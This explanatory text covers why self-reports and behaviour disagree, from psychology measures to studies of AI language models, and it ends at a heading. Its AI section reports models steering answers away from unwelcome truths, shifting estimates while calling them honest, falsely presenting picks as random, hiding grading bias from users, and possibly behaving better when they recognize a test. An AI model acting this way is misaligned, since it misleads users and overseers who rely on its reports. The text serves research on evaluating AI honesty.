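Suppose researchers ask several hundred people how generous they are, then give each of them $10 and record how much they share. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between the two. The *attenuation formula* shows by how much:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The true *r* is the correlation that two perfectly reliable measures would show. Suppose it is .5, and the reliability is .8 for the questionnaire and .36 for the single choice, the lower of the figures for economic games. The square root of .8 × .36 is about .54, so the researchers should expect a correlation of about .5 × .54, or .27. Self-reported generosity would then seem to explain 7% of the variance in sharing instead of 25%.

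Repeating the choice recovers part of the loss. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of *k* measures:

reliability of the average = *k* × reliability of one ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × reliability of one)

If everyone makes four such choices in different weeks, the reliability of their average is 1.44 ÷ 2.08, or about .69, and the expected correlation rises to about .37. Ten choices would raise it to .41. An unlimited number would raise it only to .45, because the questionnaire still contains error. The formula assumes that the choices measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent if someone makes all four choices in one sitting, since the same bad mood could affect each of them.

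Readers can also reverse the attenuation formula by dividing a published correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of .05 implies a true one of about .09, so noise can't have reduced a strong correlation to .05. The correlation of about .08 between wise-reasoning scores and donations in nine countries would become about .19 if the reliabilities were .48 for the scores and .36 for the donations.

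The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 people, a correlation of .27 has a 95% confidence interval from about .08 to .44, which the correction widens to .14 to .83. If a measure is almost completely unreliable, as the three test emails may be, nearly any true correlation could produce the observed one.

Noise is common in laboratory tasks. Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, cite average correlations of 0 to .20 between the two kinds of measure for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. They attribute the weak correlations partly to the purpose of the tasks. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the color of a word's letters, and they are slower when the word GREEN appears in red. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, which makes the task excellent for experiments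 but leaves few differences between people to measure.

Reliability is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the variance between people is 20 and the error variance is 30, reliability is .4. In a more varied group, where the variance between people is 70, the same task with the same error has a reliability of .7. When nearly everyone behaves well, people differ little, so their moral conduct is hard to measure reliably, however carefully researchers record it.

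### Check whether the question fits the conduct

Some correlations are too low for measurement error to explain. Armitage and Christian discuss Corey's 1937 study of cheating, which used an established, reliable attitude scale but found a correlation of only .02 between attitudes and behavior. Even if the scale had a reliability of .9 and the behavioral measure had a reliability of just .1, the true correlation would be only about .07.

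The psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen noted that researchers often used general attitudes, such as a person's attitude to religion, to predict specific actions, such as going to church. They recommended measuring attitude and behavior for the same action, target, context and time, a rule psychologists call the *principle of compatibility*. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the research in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* and found strong relations only where attitude and behavior matched closely in at least action and target.

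Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether Nadia will put money in the food bank's donation box in the lobby this week. Asking her how good charity is leaves out both the food bank and the week. She may think charity is very good but prefer another cause, or she may have already given. A compatible question would ask how good it would be for her to put money in that box this week.

But the closer a narrowed question comes to asking Nadia what she is about to do, the less we learn about her moral understanding. Studies of moral knowledge are usually about something general, so instead of narrowing the question, they should measure a broader range of conduct, for instance by adding up a year's gifts to every cause.

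Measures may also disagree because one captures people at their best and the other captures how they usually behave. Dang and colleagues argue that many tasks encourage people to do as well as they can, while questionnaires ask about ordinary life. They cite a study in which manipulative, psychopathic and narcissistic traits were strongly related to how much empathy people reported, but not to their scores on highly reliable tests of empathy. People with these traits seem able to empathize but not inclined to. Tests of moral reasoning likewise show what people can work out when asked, which may not be what they think about when a student emails them.

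Matching the measures more closely sometimes reduces the disagreement. *Decomposing Self-Control* introduced a task in which people pursued a goal despite temptation, distraction and unpleasantness. The total score on this task correlated with self-reported self-control at .19, whereas conventional tasks had no significant correlation. The temptation part seemed to account for most of the link. But .19 is a low correlation, so most of the disagreement remained.

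### What children knew and whether they cheated

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the link between moral knowledge and conduct. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), they gave American schoolchildren several tests of moral understanding. In one, called Provocations, pupils read about Helen, who cheated because nearly everyone else in her class was cheating. The pupils judged whether she was right, wrong but excusable, or simply wrong. Hartshorne and May also gave the children schoolwork on which they could cheat by misusing an answer sheet.

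A negative correlation in this table means that children with higher knowledge scores cheated less.

| Knowledge test | Individual pupils | Pupils, corrected for noise | Class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | −.04 | −.05 | +.28 |
| Duties | −.25 | −.32 | −.35 |
| Comprehensions (choosing what to do) | −.18 | −.24 | −.80 |
| Provocations | −.15 | −.20 | −.53 |
| Applications | −.40 | −.52 | −.49 |
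| Vocabulary | −.15 | −.18 | −.51 |

Hartshorne and May called the relation between moral knowledge and conduct in individuals nearly negligible. The Applications test initially showed a stronger relation than that, but the result didn't hold up. When they used shorter versions of the tests and a different form of cheating, in which pupils added to their own scores, the Applications test's correlation with cheating was only −.09. No test had a correlation stronger than −.18, or −.30 after correction. Knowledge scores had correlations of .12 to .45 with helpfulness, but the helpfulness scores came from teachers, who may give bright pupils too much credit.

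The tests measured a general level of understanding, while each opportunity to cheat was a particular temptation. Answers to single questions about cheating matched pupils' conduct better than their overall test scores did. Of the 14 pupils who thought it was right for a boy named John to cheat to help his class win a contest, 13 had cheated themselves. But 72% of the 299 who thought it was wrong had also cheated, so disapproval of cheating was a poor sign of honesty.

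Hartshorne and May then tried to build a better test from the questions that best separated 25 very honest pupils from 25 very dishonest ones. The new test separated those pupils well because its questions had been chosen to do so. Among 50 new pupils, the difference between the honest and dishonest groups' test scores shrank to 2.7 standard errors, while their cheating scores differed by 12. Hartshorne and May required three standard errors and dismissed the result. By today's usual standard of about two, it would count as evidence of a link, though a far weaker one than that found in the original pupils.

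The class averages in the last column correlate much more strongly than the individual scores, but noise reduction from averaging doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers had grouped the pupils at random, the group averages would have correlated about as strongly as the individual scores. Averaging many people shrinks the real differences between groups along with the errors, whereas averaging many acts by one person shrinks only the errors.

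Pupils in a real class share a teacher and a school, which may encourage both better answers and more honest work, even if the pupils with the best answers aren't the most honest. Intelligence explains some of the class correlations but not all. When Hartshorne and May held it constant, the correlation for Comprehensions hardly changed (−.73), while the one for Vocabulary almost disappeared (−.05). These results come from 18 classes at most. Modern researchers comparing schools or countries could make the same mistake if they treated a correlation between averages as one that holds for individuals.

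Later researchers averaged scores over several acts instead. *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley, 1983) returned to Hartshorne and May's data on altruism. Two behavioral tests correlated at only about .20 on average, but five of them combined correlated at .61 with the children's reputations among teachers and classmates. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the five together had a reliability of about .56, so one test alone would have correlated with reputation at only about .37.

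The reanalysis shows that some children were consistently more helpful than others, which a single test could easily miss. It doesn't show that those children knew more about right and wrong.

### Check who exaggerates, and by how much

Exaggeration doesn't always spoil a comparison. In the three invented cases below, students who took an ethics class and other students report their gifts to a food bank.

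| | Ethics students | Other students | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exaggeration | Gave $120, reported $150 | Gave $100, reported $130 | $20, which is correct |
| Ethics students exaggerate more | Gave $100, reported $140 | Gave $100, reported $120 | $20, though there is none |
| Other students exaggerate more | Gave $120, reported $130 | Gave $100, reported $130 | None, though there is one of $20 |

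Two groups that exaggerate equally may do so by the same percentage, which would widen any dollar gap between them. If both groups in the first case overstated their gifts by half, they would report $180 and $150. The ethics students would still appear to give 20% more, but the gap in dollars would grow from $20 to $30.

Even in a randomized study, a lesson can change how people answer questions about their behavior. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* cites a program against school bullying after which pupils reported more violence, while teachers' reports and objective measures showed less. The pupils had apparently learned to notice bullying. An ethics lesson could likewise make students more aware of their own faults, or more anxious to hide them. A survey could then show harm or benefit even if their conduct hadn't changed.

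Exaggeration can also create a link between two self-reports. Here are four more invented people, with their real levels of wisdom and good conduct and the amount each person adds to both in self-reports.

| | Real wisdom | Real conduct | Added to both | Reported wisdom | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Farid | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Grace | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
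| Hugo | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Real wisdom and real conduct have a correlation of 0, since the wiser pair behaves no better on average than the other pair. Reported wisdom correlates at .5 with reported conduct but at 0 with real conduct. The professors' emails followed the same pattern, since ethicists' attitudes were related to the reply rates they claimed but not to their actual replies.

If two scores share only exaggeration, their correlation is the square root of the product of the shares of variance that exaggeration explains in each. In the example, it explains half the variance in each score, and √(.5 × .5) = .5. If it explained a tenth, the correlation would be .1, about as large as many found in research on wisdom. It would have to explain about a fifth to produce the strongest correlation in the nine-country survey, between wise reasoning and following pandemic rules.

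Comparing outcomes from different sources can reveal the inflation. In the French school study, students' ratings of their own diligence and self-control correlated at .13 to .19 with the homework time they reported, compared with .06 to .08 for teachers' ratings. But teachers' ratings correlated more strongly with school records of lateness, absence and punishments, at .40 to .47, compared with .13 to .27 for students' ratings. If the researchers had looked only at reported homework time, they would have concluded that students were the better judges.

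### Consider motives last

Some disagreement may remain after these checks. A person who praises generosity and gives little may be deceiving herself, lack the willpower to do what she intends, or mainly want to look generous. These explanations predict different results if researchers change the situation.

| What researchers could do | Self-deception | Weak will | Concern to look moral |
|---|---|---|---|
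| Pay people for accurate private predictions of their giving | They still predict too much | Those who know their weakness predict less | They predict less than they would in public |
| Let other people see the gifts | Giving changes little | Giving may rise a little | Giving rises sharply |
| Privately offer to deduct a gift from next month's pay | Few accept, because they think they already give enough | Many accept | Few accept |

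These predictions are simplified, and one person may fit more than one column. For example, weak-willed people can be too optimistic about how much they will give next month, which looks like self-deception. Repeated observation would help distinguish self-deception from misremembering. After seeing their receipts, people who misremembered should correct their estimates, while people who deceive themselves should go on overestimating their giving if they can explain the receipts away.

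Researchers studying weak will should also follow the same people over time. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people repeatedly took a short test of restraint during daily life. When someone did worse than usual, they were more likely to snack in the next hour, but people who did worse than others on the test didn't snack more overall. Comparing people with each other just once would have missed the connection. Moral lapses may work the same way, with people failing when tired at things they normally manage.

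The disagreement may involve none of these motives. Someone who gives less than she thinks ideal may need the money, or may have changed her mind since the survey. Researchers should ask about such reasons before they settle on an unflattering explanation, although the answers will again be self-reports.

### Do questionnaires predict better than tasks?

Dang and colleagues recommend that researchers study differences between people only with reliable measures, which in practice include most questionnaires and a few tasks. They would keep unreliable tasks for experiments and for tracking changes in one person. Critics can accept this advice and still doubt that questionnaires predict behavior better than tasks do.

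In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 online workers 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks measuring self-control and related traits, though not morality. Questionnaire scores did not predict task scores, or vice versa. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes in participants' lives, while the tasks mostly did not.

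Noise doesn't fully explain the tasks' failure. Eisenberg and colleagues combined the task results into five broad scores, which were highly reliable when 150 people repeated everything within four months but still predicted little. Dang and colleagues accept that correcting for unreliability doesn't always raise the correlations, so they also stress the difference between a structured task and everyday life. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) also reports reliable tests of attention control, though its researchers deliberately left out tasks scored like the Stroop.

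*Relating psychiatric symptoms and self-regulation during the COVID-19 crisis* found that questionnaires predicted psychiatric symptoms better than tasks did, but it notes that participants also reported their own symptoms, so the shared self-report method may have inflated the questionnaires' advantage. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* makes a related point in favor of tasks, which depend less on people's insight into themselves and on their wish to give acceptable answers.

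The French study avoids this problem because its discipline scores came from school records. The students' own questionnaires correlated with those scores at .13 to .27, only modestly better overall than the task's .15. Only the teachers' questionnaires did clearly better than the task. The task's results were about as stable from year to year as the questionnaires', so the task probably did worse because it was narrow. It measured whether students did subtraction instead of watching videos over nine minutes, while the records covered a whole school year.

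Teachers may have used what they knew of students' punishments when they filled in the questionnaires. But their ratings also predicted the following year's discipline after the researchers controlled for current discipline.

This dispute is about behavioral tasks, not records of what people did. Even if a questionnaire predicts discipline better than a nine-minute exercise does, that doesn't show that questionnaires measure voting better than the voting register, or giving better than a charity's receipts.

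### A checklist for reading a published claim

1. **Find out what someone observed.** "Behavior" in a title may mean what participants said they did. Look for the test, observer or record behind each result.
2. **Count the occasions.** One gift or three emails can't reveal much about a person's habits, though they may be enough to compare large groups.
3. **Work out the highest correlation the measures allow.** This is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of .8 and .36, even a perfect link would appear as .54, so .27 is less weak than it looks.
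4. **Compare the question with the conduct.** They should concern the same action, target, context and time, or the conduct should be as broad as the question.
5. **Check what each data point represents.** A correlation between classes, schools or countries may not exist between the people in them.
6. **Ask whether one group had more reason to exaggerate.** After an ethics lesson, the students who took it may have.
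7. **Be suspicious when both measures come from the same person.** See whether the link survives when the conduct comes from a record or another observer.
8. **If the paper blames hypocrisy, look for evidence of motive.** A gap between words and conduct isn't enough. The researchers should have shown, for example, that people behave better when someone is watching.

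## Comparing what AI systems say they value with what they do

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same kinds of questionnaires as professors and students. They are easier to study in some ways, because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times. In a new conversation, the model normally has no access to its earlier answers, so it can't adjust new ones to match. But much of what a model does is also text, so a study of the value-action gap, the difference between the values an AI system states and those its actions express, may only compare one written answer with another.

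### Following altruism from questionnaire to choice

Researchers borrow most of their methods for eliciting a model's values from psychology. They give the model value questionnaires or personality inventories, or ask it directly which of two values matters more. To test its behavior, they have it choose between actions, write advice, play games or carry out a task with software.

| Test | What the model does | What a high score shows |
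|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Rates how well statements about helping others describe it | It describes itself as altruistic |
| Word sorting | Sorts words such as "generous" and "greedy" under self-interest or other-interest | It connects good words with helping others |
| Forced choice | Advises a friend with $100 either to keep it all or to donate it all | It recommends giving in an imagined case |
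| Game | Divides money between itself and another player | It gives within the rules of the game |
| Agent task | Uses software to send money to someone, while researchers record its effort | It works hard for that recipient |

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested 24 models from nine companies using self-ratings, a word-sorting task and forced choices. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and older and smaller models. All 24 tended to sort kind words under other-interest and unkind words under self-interest. The human version of the sorting task, the Implicit Association Test, times people's responses to detect associations they may not admit to. Models have no comparable reaction times, so the sorting mainly shows that they know what the words mean.

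The models' self-ratings averaged 5.65 out of 7, which Andric rescaled to 77.5%, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric concludes from this 12-point difference that models overestimate their own altruism. Of the 24 models, 18 did so by more than five points. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and altruistic choices 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose altruistically 85% of the time, slightly above its self-rating of 81%.

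But the two percentages measure different things. A model that rates every statement 5 out of 7 gets a self-rating of 67%, but that doesn't predict that it will choose the altruistic option two-thirds of the time. If it would give away $30 of $100, its self-rating may be fair. But if it can only give all the money or none, it may give none every time and score 0%.

The correlation avoids this problem because it depends only on whether models with higher self-ratings also choose altruistically more often. It was .36, with a 95% interval from −.04 to .66. A sample of 24 models is too small to show whether self-ratings predict choices quite well or not at all.

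The models' choices were also framed as advice to a friend. Andric used this framing because it makes models hedge less, but acknowledges that it measures what they recommend for others. A model that advises a friend not to swim out to a drowning stranger may be giving sound safety advice.

### Putting both measures on one scale

Medical decisions let researchers measure the values a model states and the values its decisions express in the same units. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much worse it is to miss an illness than to diagnose one that isn't there. Separately, they gave the models patients' details and asked how likely the illness was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

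Suppose a model's answer is that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it can't defer, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 10%, because at 10% the one-in-ten chance of the worse error balances the nine-in-ten chance of the lesser one. If it only starts diagnosing at 25%, its decisions imply that a missed illness is three times as bad.

The study covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The costs the models reported matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and on whether the question concerned a particular patient. With three options, random guessing would match about 33%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was below that in both versions of the question.

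Costs that the researchers calculated from the models' decisions matched 61% to 82% of those decisions. The researchers chose these costs to fit the same decisions, which gives them an advantage over the self-reports but doesn't explain why the self-reports did so badly. The study tests whether models can describe how they make recommendations, but the cases were only descriptions of patients, so no patient's treatment depended on the result.

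### Broad traits and specific questions

Other studies start from personality. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about self-regulation and the *Big Five* traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models ranged from a small version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then used a card game to test risk-taking, word associations to test bias, and moral dilemmas to test *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion.

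Another test measured honesty. Models answered factual questions, half of which included invented names, and stated how confident they were. They then reviewed their answers and stated their confidence again. A model counted as honest if its confidence matched its accuracy and stayed consistent on review. This is a narrow kind of honesty, because an overconfident model may be wrong about what it knows without concealing anything.

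Only about 24% of the links between models' self-reported traits and their behavior on tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Instructing models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on their sycophancy.

That instruction is stronger evidence of a gap than the 52% figure, which depends on whether models resemble people. If agreeable models were reliably less sycophantic, the researchers would have counted that as a failure, even though the questionnaire would have helped predict sycophancy. The questions were also much broader than the behavior they were compared with, and even in people, broad traits seldom correlate with specific acts at more than .20.

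Most of the same researchers tested whether better questions would help. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models (including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1) about each specific behavior before testing it. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious.

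| Conduct | Correlation with self-report in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | .22 | .12 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −.59 | −.66 |

Specific questions predicted conduct much better than the Big Five personality traits, none of which correlated above .07 with honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking. Within one conversation, the correlation for specific questions averaged .40 across these three kinds of conduct, about as high as the correlation between people's intentions and behavior.

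Models described their own sycophancy similarly whether they were then tested in the same conversation or in a separate one (a correlation of .59), but how sycophantically they behaved in one setting was unrelated to how they behaved in the other (−.02). Answering the questions first had apparently changed their behavior. People don't usually give a model a questionnaire before using it, so the results from separate conversations are a better guide to ordinary use.

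The negative figures for stereotypes mean that models reported stronger intentions to avoid bias when they showed more of it, so anyone who relied on their answers to choose a setting would choose the more biased one. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this as consistent with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. Including the stereotype figures lowers the same-conversation average from .40 to .25.

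The evidence for trusting self-reports is strongest for honesty, where most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. But this is an average, and the models differed widely. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, while Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation for honesty was −.73 even within one conversation.

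### Questions written for models

Questionnaires designed for humans may miss ways that models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

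The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only .09. After correction for unreliable measurement, the correlations for four of the five traits were still close to zero. The exception was wordiness (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help), which correlated at .40 before correction and .71 after.

People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, but the models' self-reported caution correlated with those ratings at −.14. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less cautious than the average model, while people judged it far more cautious. Contreras also collected self-reports using short scenarios about the same tendencies instead of direct statements, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders.

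The study also had three AI models rate the replies. For responsiveness, a trait that includes adapting to the user, self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI ratings but only .18 with the human ones. This resembles shared-method inflation, since the AI ratings and the self-reports may both reflect the same idea of what a good assistant is like. If Contreras had used only AI raters, the questionnaire would have seemed to measure responsiveness fairly well.

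### Ten values and 3,000 requests for advice

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured ten values, such as benevolence and security, that are closer to morality than wordiness is. They used a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how similar they are to people in short descriptions. They then turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values.

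Ten models took both tests, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. So did 47 Americans, though they answered far fewer questions about the posts. The correlation between how highly participants rated each value and how often they chose it was .32 for the models and .41 for the people.

Each of these correlations is calculated from ten values, so a correlation of .32 has a 95% interval of roughly −.39 to .79, and the study can't distinguish a weak relationship from a strong one. The ten models add less information than ten people would because the models made almost the same choices. The correlation between any two models was .99 or above, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98.

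This similarity also makes it impossible to test whether models that rate benevolence more highly choose it more often, because questionnaire scores cannot predict differences in conduct if the models all choose alike.

People showed nearly as large a gap as the models did, and the average person's choices correlated with the average model's at .99. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the tests. People and models may both have often chosen the most sensible advice. A person who cares about power, for example, will still avoid the action that expresses it if that action is bad advice in most of the posts.

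Models did know which actions expressed which values. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best fit a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The researchers call this resistance to role-play, but even someone who strongly values achievement may reasonably put her family first in a particular case.

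### Allowing a model to answer "it depends"

Measured gaps can also depend on which answers a model is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this on 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked each model to choose between two values at a time from a set of 16, which included truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often the model preferred them. They then ranked the values by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated the two rankings.

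In one version, the model had to choose between two values every time. In another, it could also answer that they mattered equally or that the choice depended on the situation, and the researchers left these neutral answers out of the ranking.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely, about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
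| May answer neutrally | Must choose | Higher, about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer neutrally | May answer neutrally | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first two rows use the same model and dilemmas, so the difference comes from how the model was asked. When a model has no real preference between privacy and respect but has to name one, its answer adds noise to the ranking. Leaving such pairs out keeps the stronger preferences, which are more likely to appear in the model's choices.

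Some models answered neutrally in almost every dilemma, so the low figures in the last row don't show that the models were hypocritical. If a model makes a definite choice in only 100 of 3,000 dilemmas, the ranking of all 16 values is based on those 100 choices. The correlation leaves out the model's most common response, that the right action depends on the situation.

Andric's study shows the same problem. In a pilot test that offered selfish, altruistic and balanced options, every model chose the balanced one every time. Andric then removed that option, so the 65.6% reflects what models recommend when they can't give their usual answer. The multiple-choice questions in *Knowing But Not Doing* had no neutral option either. Neither study can distinguish a weak preference from a strong one that the model fails to follow.

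### How many models a correlation rests on

Some studies compare values or settings within a single model, so a study of 24 models may not base its correlation on 24 data points.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Andric | Different models | 24 |
| Contreras | Different models | 25 |
| Huang and colleagues | Different values in one model, or in the average model | 10 |
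| Mahajan and colleagues | Different values in one model | 16 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | One model under different settings | About 54 for each model |

A company choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that rates itself as more honest behaves more honestly. Only studies that compare different models address this. Comparing values within a model can show whether it acts most on the values it rates highest. Comparing settings, such as how much randomness the model uses, can show whether its self-reports and conduct change together. They could do so even if the model rates itself as more honest than another model that behaves more honestly.

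Models are also less independent of one another than people in a survey. Seven of Andric's 24 models came from OpenAI, and models from one company tend to share data and training methods, so the 24 provide less information than 24 unrelated models would. Contreras checked for this by leaving out each developer in turn, and the conclusions didn't change.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether models follow their stated values more closely when they reason before answering. The study used 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice. For each scenario, a model marked whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values that *Knowing But Not Doing* used. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of written reasoning. Two other AI models identified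 the values in the replies.

This design is better than most because the stated values and the advice concern the same scenario, and because writing advice is something chatbots really do. The researchers ran all the scenarios on GPT-4o and about 500 on three other models. The table shows how closely the stated values matched the advice in those 500, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers scored about .30.

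| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .45 | .42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .48 | .43 |
| Qwen3 8B | .44 | .40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .48 | .50 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four. All four differences are statistically significant. The study also counts the steps between a model's stated values and its replies. Moving from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step, and moving from "encourage" to "discourage" is two. By this measure, GPT-4o's immediate replies were about 3.4 steps from its stated values in each scenario, across all ten values. Reasoning added about one step in every five scenarios.

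Models can also score low by leaving their stated values out of a short reply, so the low scores don't mean that they usually advised against those values. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad while their mother is ill. A model marks benevolence, security and achievement as values to encourage, then writes about the mother's care and the family's savings. The reply doesn't mention achievement, so the scoring treats it as neutral on that value and counts a mismatch.

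The score can also be low when a model's advice mostly matches its stated values. If a model marks benevolence as a value to encourage in 100 scenarios, and its advice encourages it in 90 and is neutral in 10, the two agree 90% of the time. But the score averages the results for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage". If categories missing from the model's stated values count as zero, the average is about .32. This may help explain why GPT-4o scored near the random level on benevolence and self-direction, which it endorsed often.

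Rakshit and colleagues also tried correcting the replies. Rewriting the finished advice raised the match more reliably than revising the reasoning did. However, the rewriting system detected values with the same method used for scoring, so it could raise the score by mentioning the values being scored. People would have to read the new replies to tell whether the advice was better.

Reminding a model of its values doesn't reliably make it follow them either. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of its values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely.

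In a simpler setting, reasoning did bring actions closer to beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the small model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated where the model "believed" it was from its internal activity, and which positions it preferred from its moves. They used these estimates to calculate how much worse each move was than the best one. Reasoning reduced this loss by about 43%, but it also made the estimated beliefs less certain, which can shrink the loss by itself because the moves then seem closer in value. The task tested navigation, so it can't show whether reasoning helps a model act on moral values.

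### Making models do what they choose

Most of the conduct studied so far has consisted of answers about imagined cases. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier studies for calling such answers revealed preferences. The researchers had 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they picked. This resembles paying people according to their choices, though nobody knows whether a model loses anything by doing extra work, as a person does by giving up money.

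In some trials, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, if two questions were otherwise alike, a model would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. The models didn't necessarily lie, however. The researchers also didn't ask them how honest they were, so the result doesn't show a gap between what the models claimed and what they did.

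The study also found some stability, in that more capable models were less likely to prefer one question to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If this holds in other settings, newer models' choices should be easier to predict from their earlier choices.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, compared models' claims of honesty with their conduct more directly. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain number would send money to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. In other conversations, the researchers reversed the rule. An honest estimate should be the same under both rules.

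Most models' estimates moved toward the good cause to some degree. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to help the good cause. In its reasoning, it started at 54 million and went down in stages to 36 million, repeatedly calling the estimate honest. Qwen models were more open, often saying in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. A model may revise an estimate for good reasons, so a single conversation can't prove bias, but comparing many conversations under opposite rules can.

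GPT models were less biased than Claude models in this test. They may be more honest, or they may care less about the donation. The researchers also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't give a fair ranking.

Stated preferences did predict conduct in another of their tests. The researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then asked them in separate conversations to pick randomly between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. Following their preferences was a failure here because the user had asked for a random choice. Most of the models still presented their picks as random.

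The test closest to ordinary work used coding agents, which can read and edit files. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to grade written answers in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but labels attributed them to different models. Both agents gave higher grades to answers labeled as coming from more capable models, and their reports to the user mostly didn't mention the labels' influence. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

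Researchers can also observe agents' habits without asking about values. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared how models handle everyday tasks and found that GPT-5.6 models tend to acknowledge uncertainty in their conclusions, while Qwen models more often leave it out. Habits were very similar within the GPT-5.6 family but differed more among Claude models, particularly between Opus and Haiku. A questionnaire result for one Claude model may therefore not apply to another.

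A test of honesty could combine these methods. Researchers could ask a model how often it would tell a user that a label had influenced its grades, and allow it to answer "it depends". In separate conversations, they could have it grade spreadsheets that differed only in their labels, and count how often it disclosed a bias that appeared in its grades. Both figures would then be percentages of cases in which a label had influenced the grades. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many models from different companies to find out whether models with higher self-reported rates also disclose bias more often.

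## Deciding how far tests of AI behavior can be trusted

The professors who received invented student emails didn't know that anyone was testing them, but a language model may be able to tell. Its training text probably includes descriptions of how researchers test AI systems, and many tests don't look like ordinary requests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, observing its behavior is still more reliable than asking what it values, but the results can be wrong.

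Companies rely heavily on tests of AI behavior. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

### Recognizing a test

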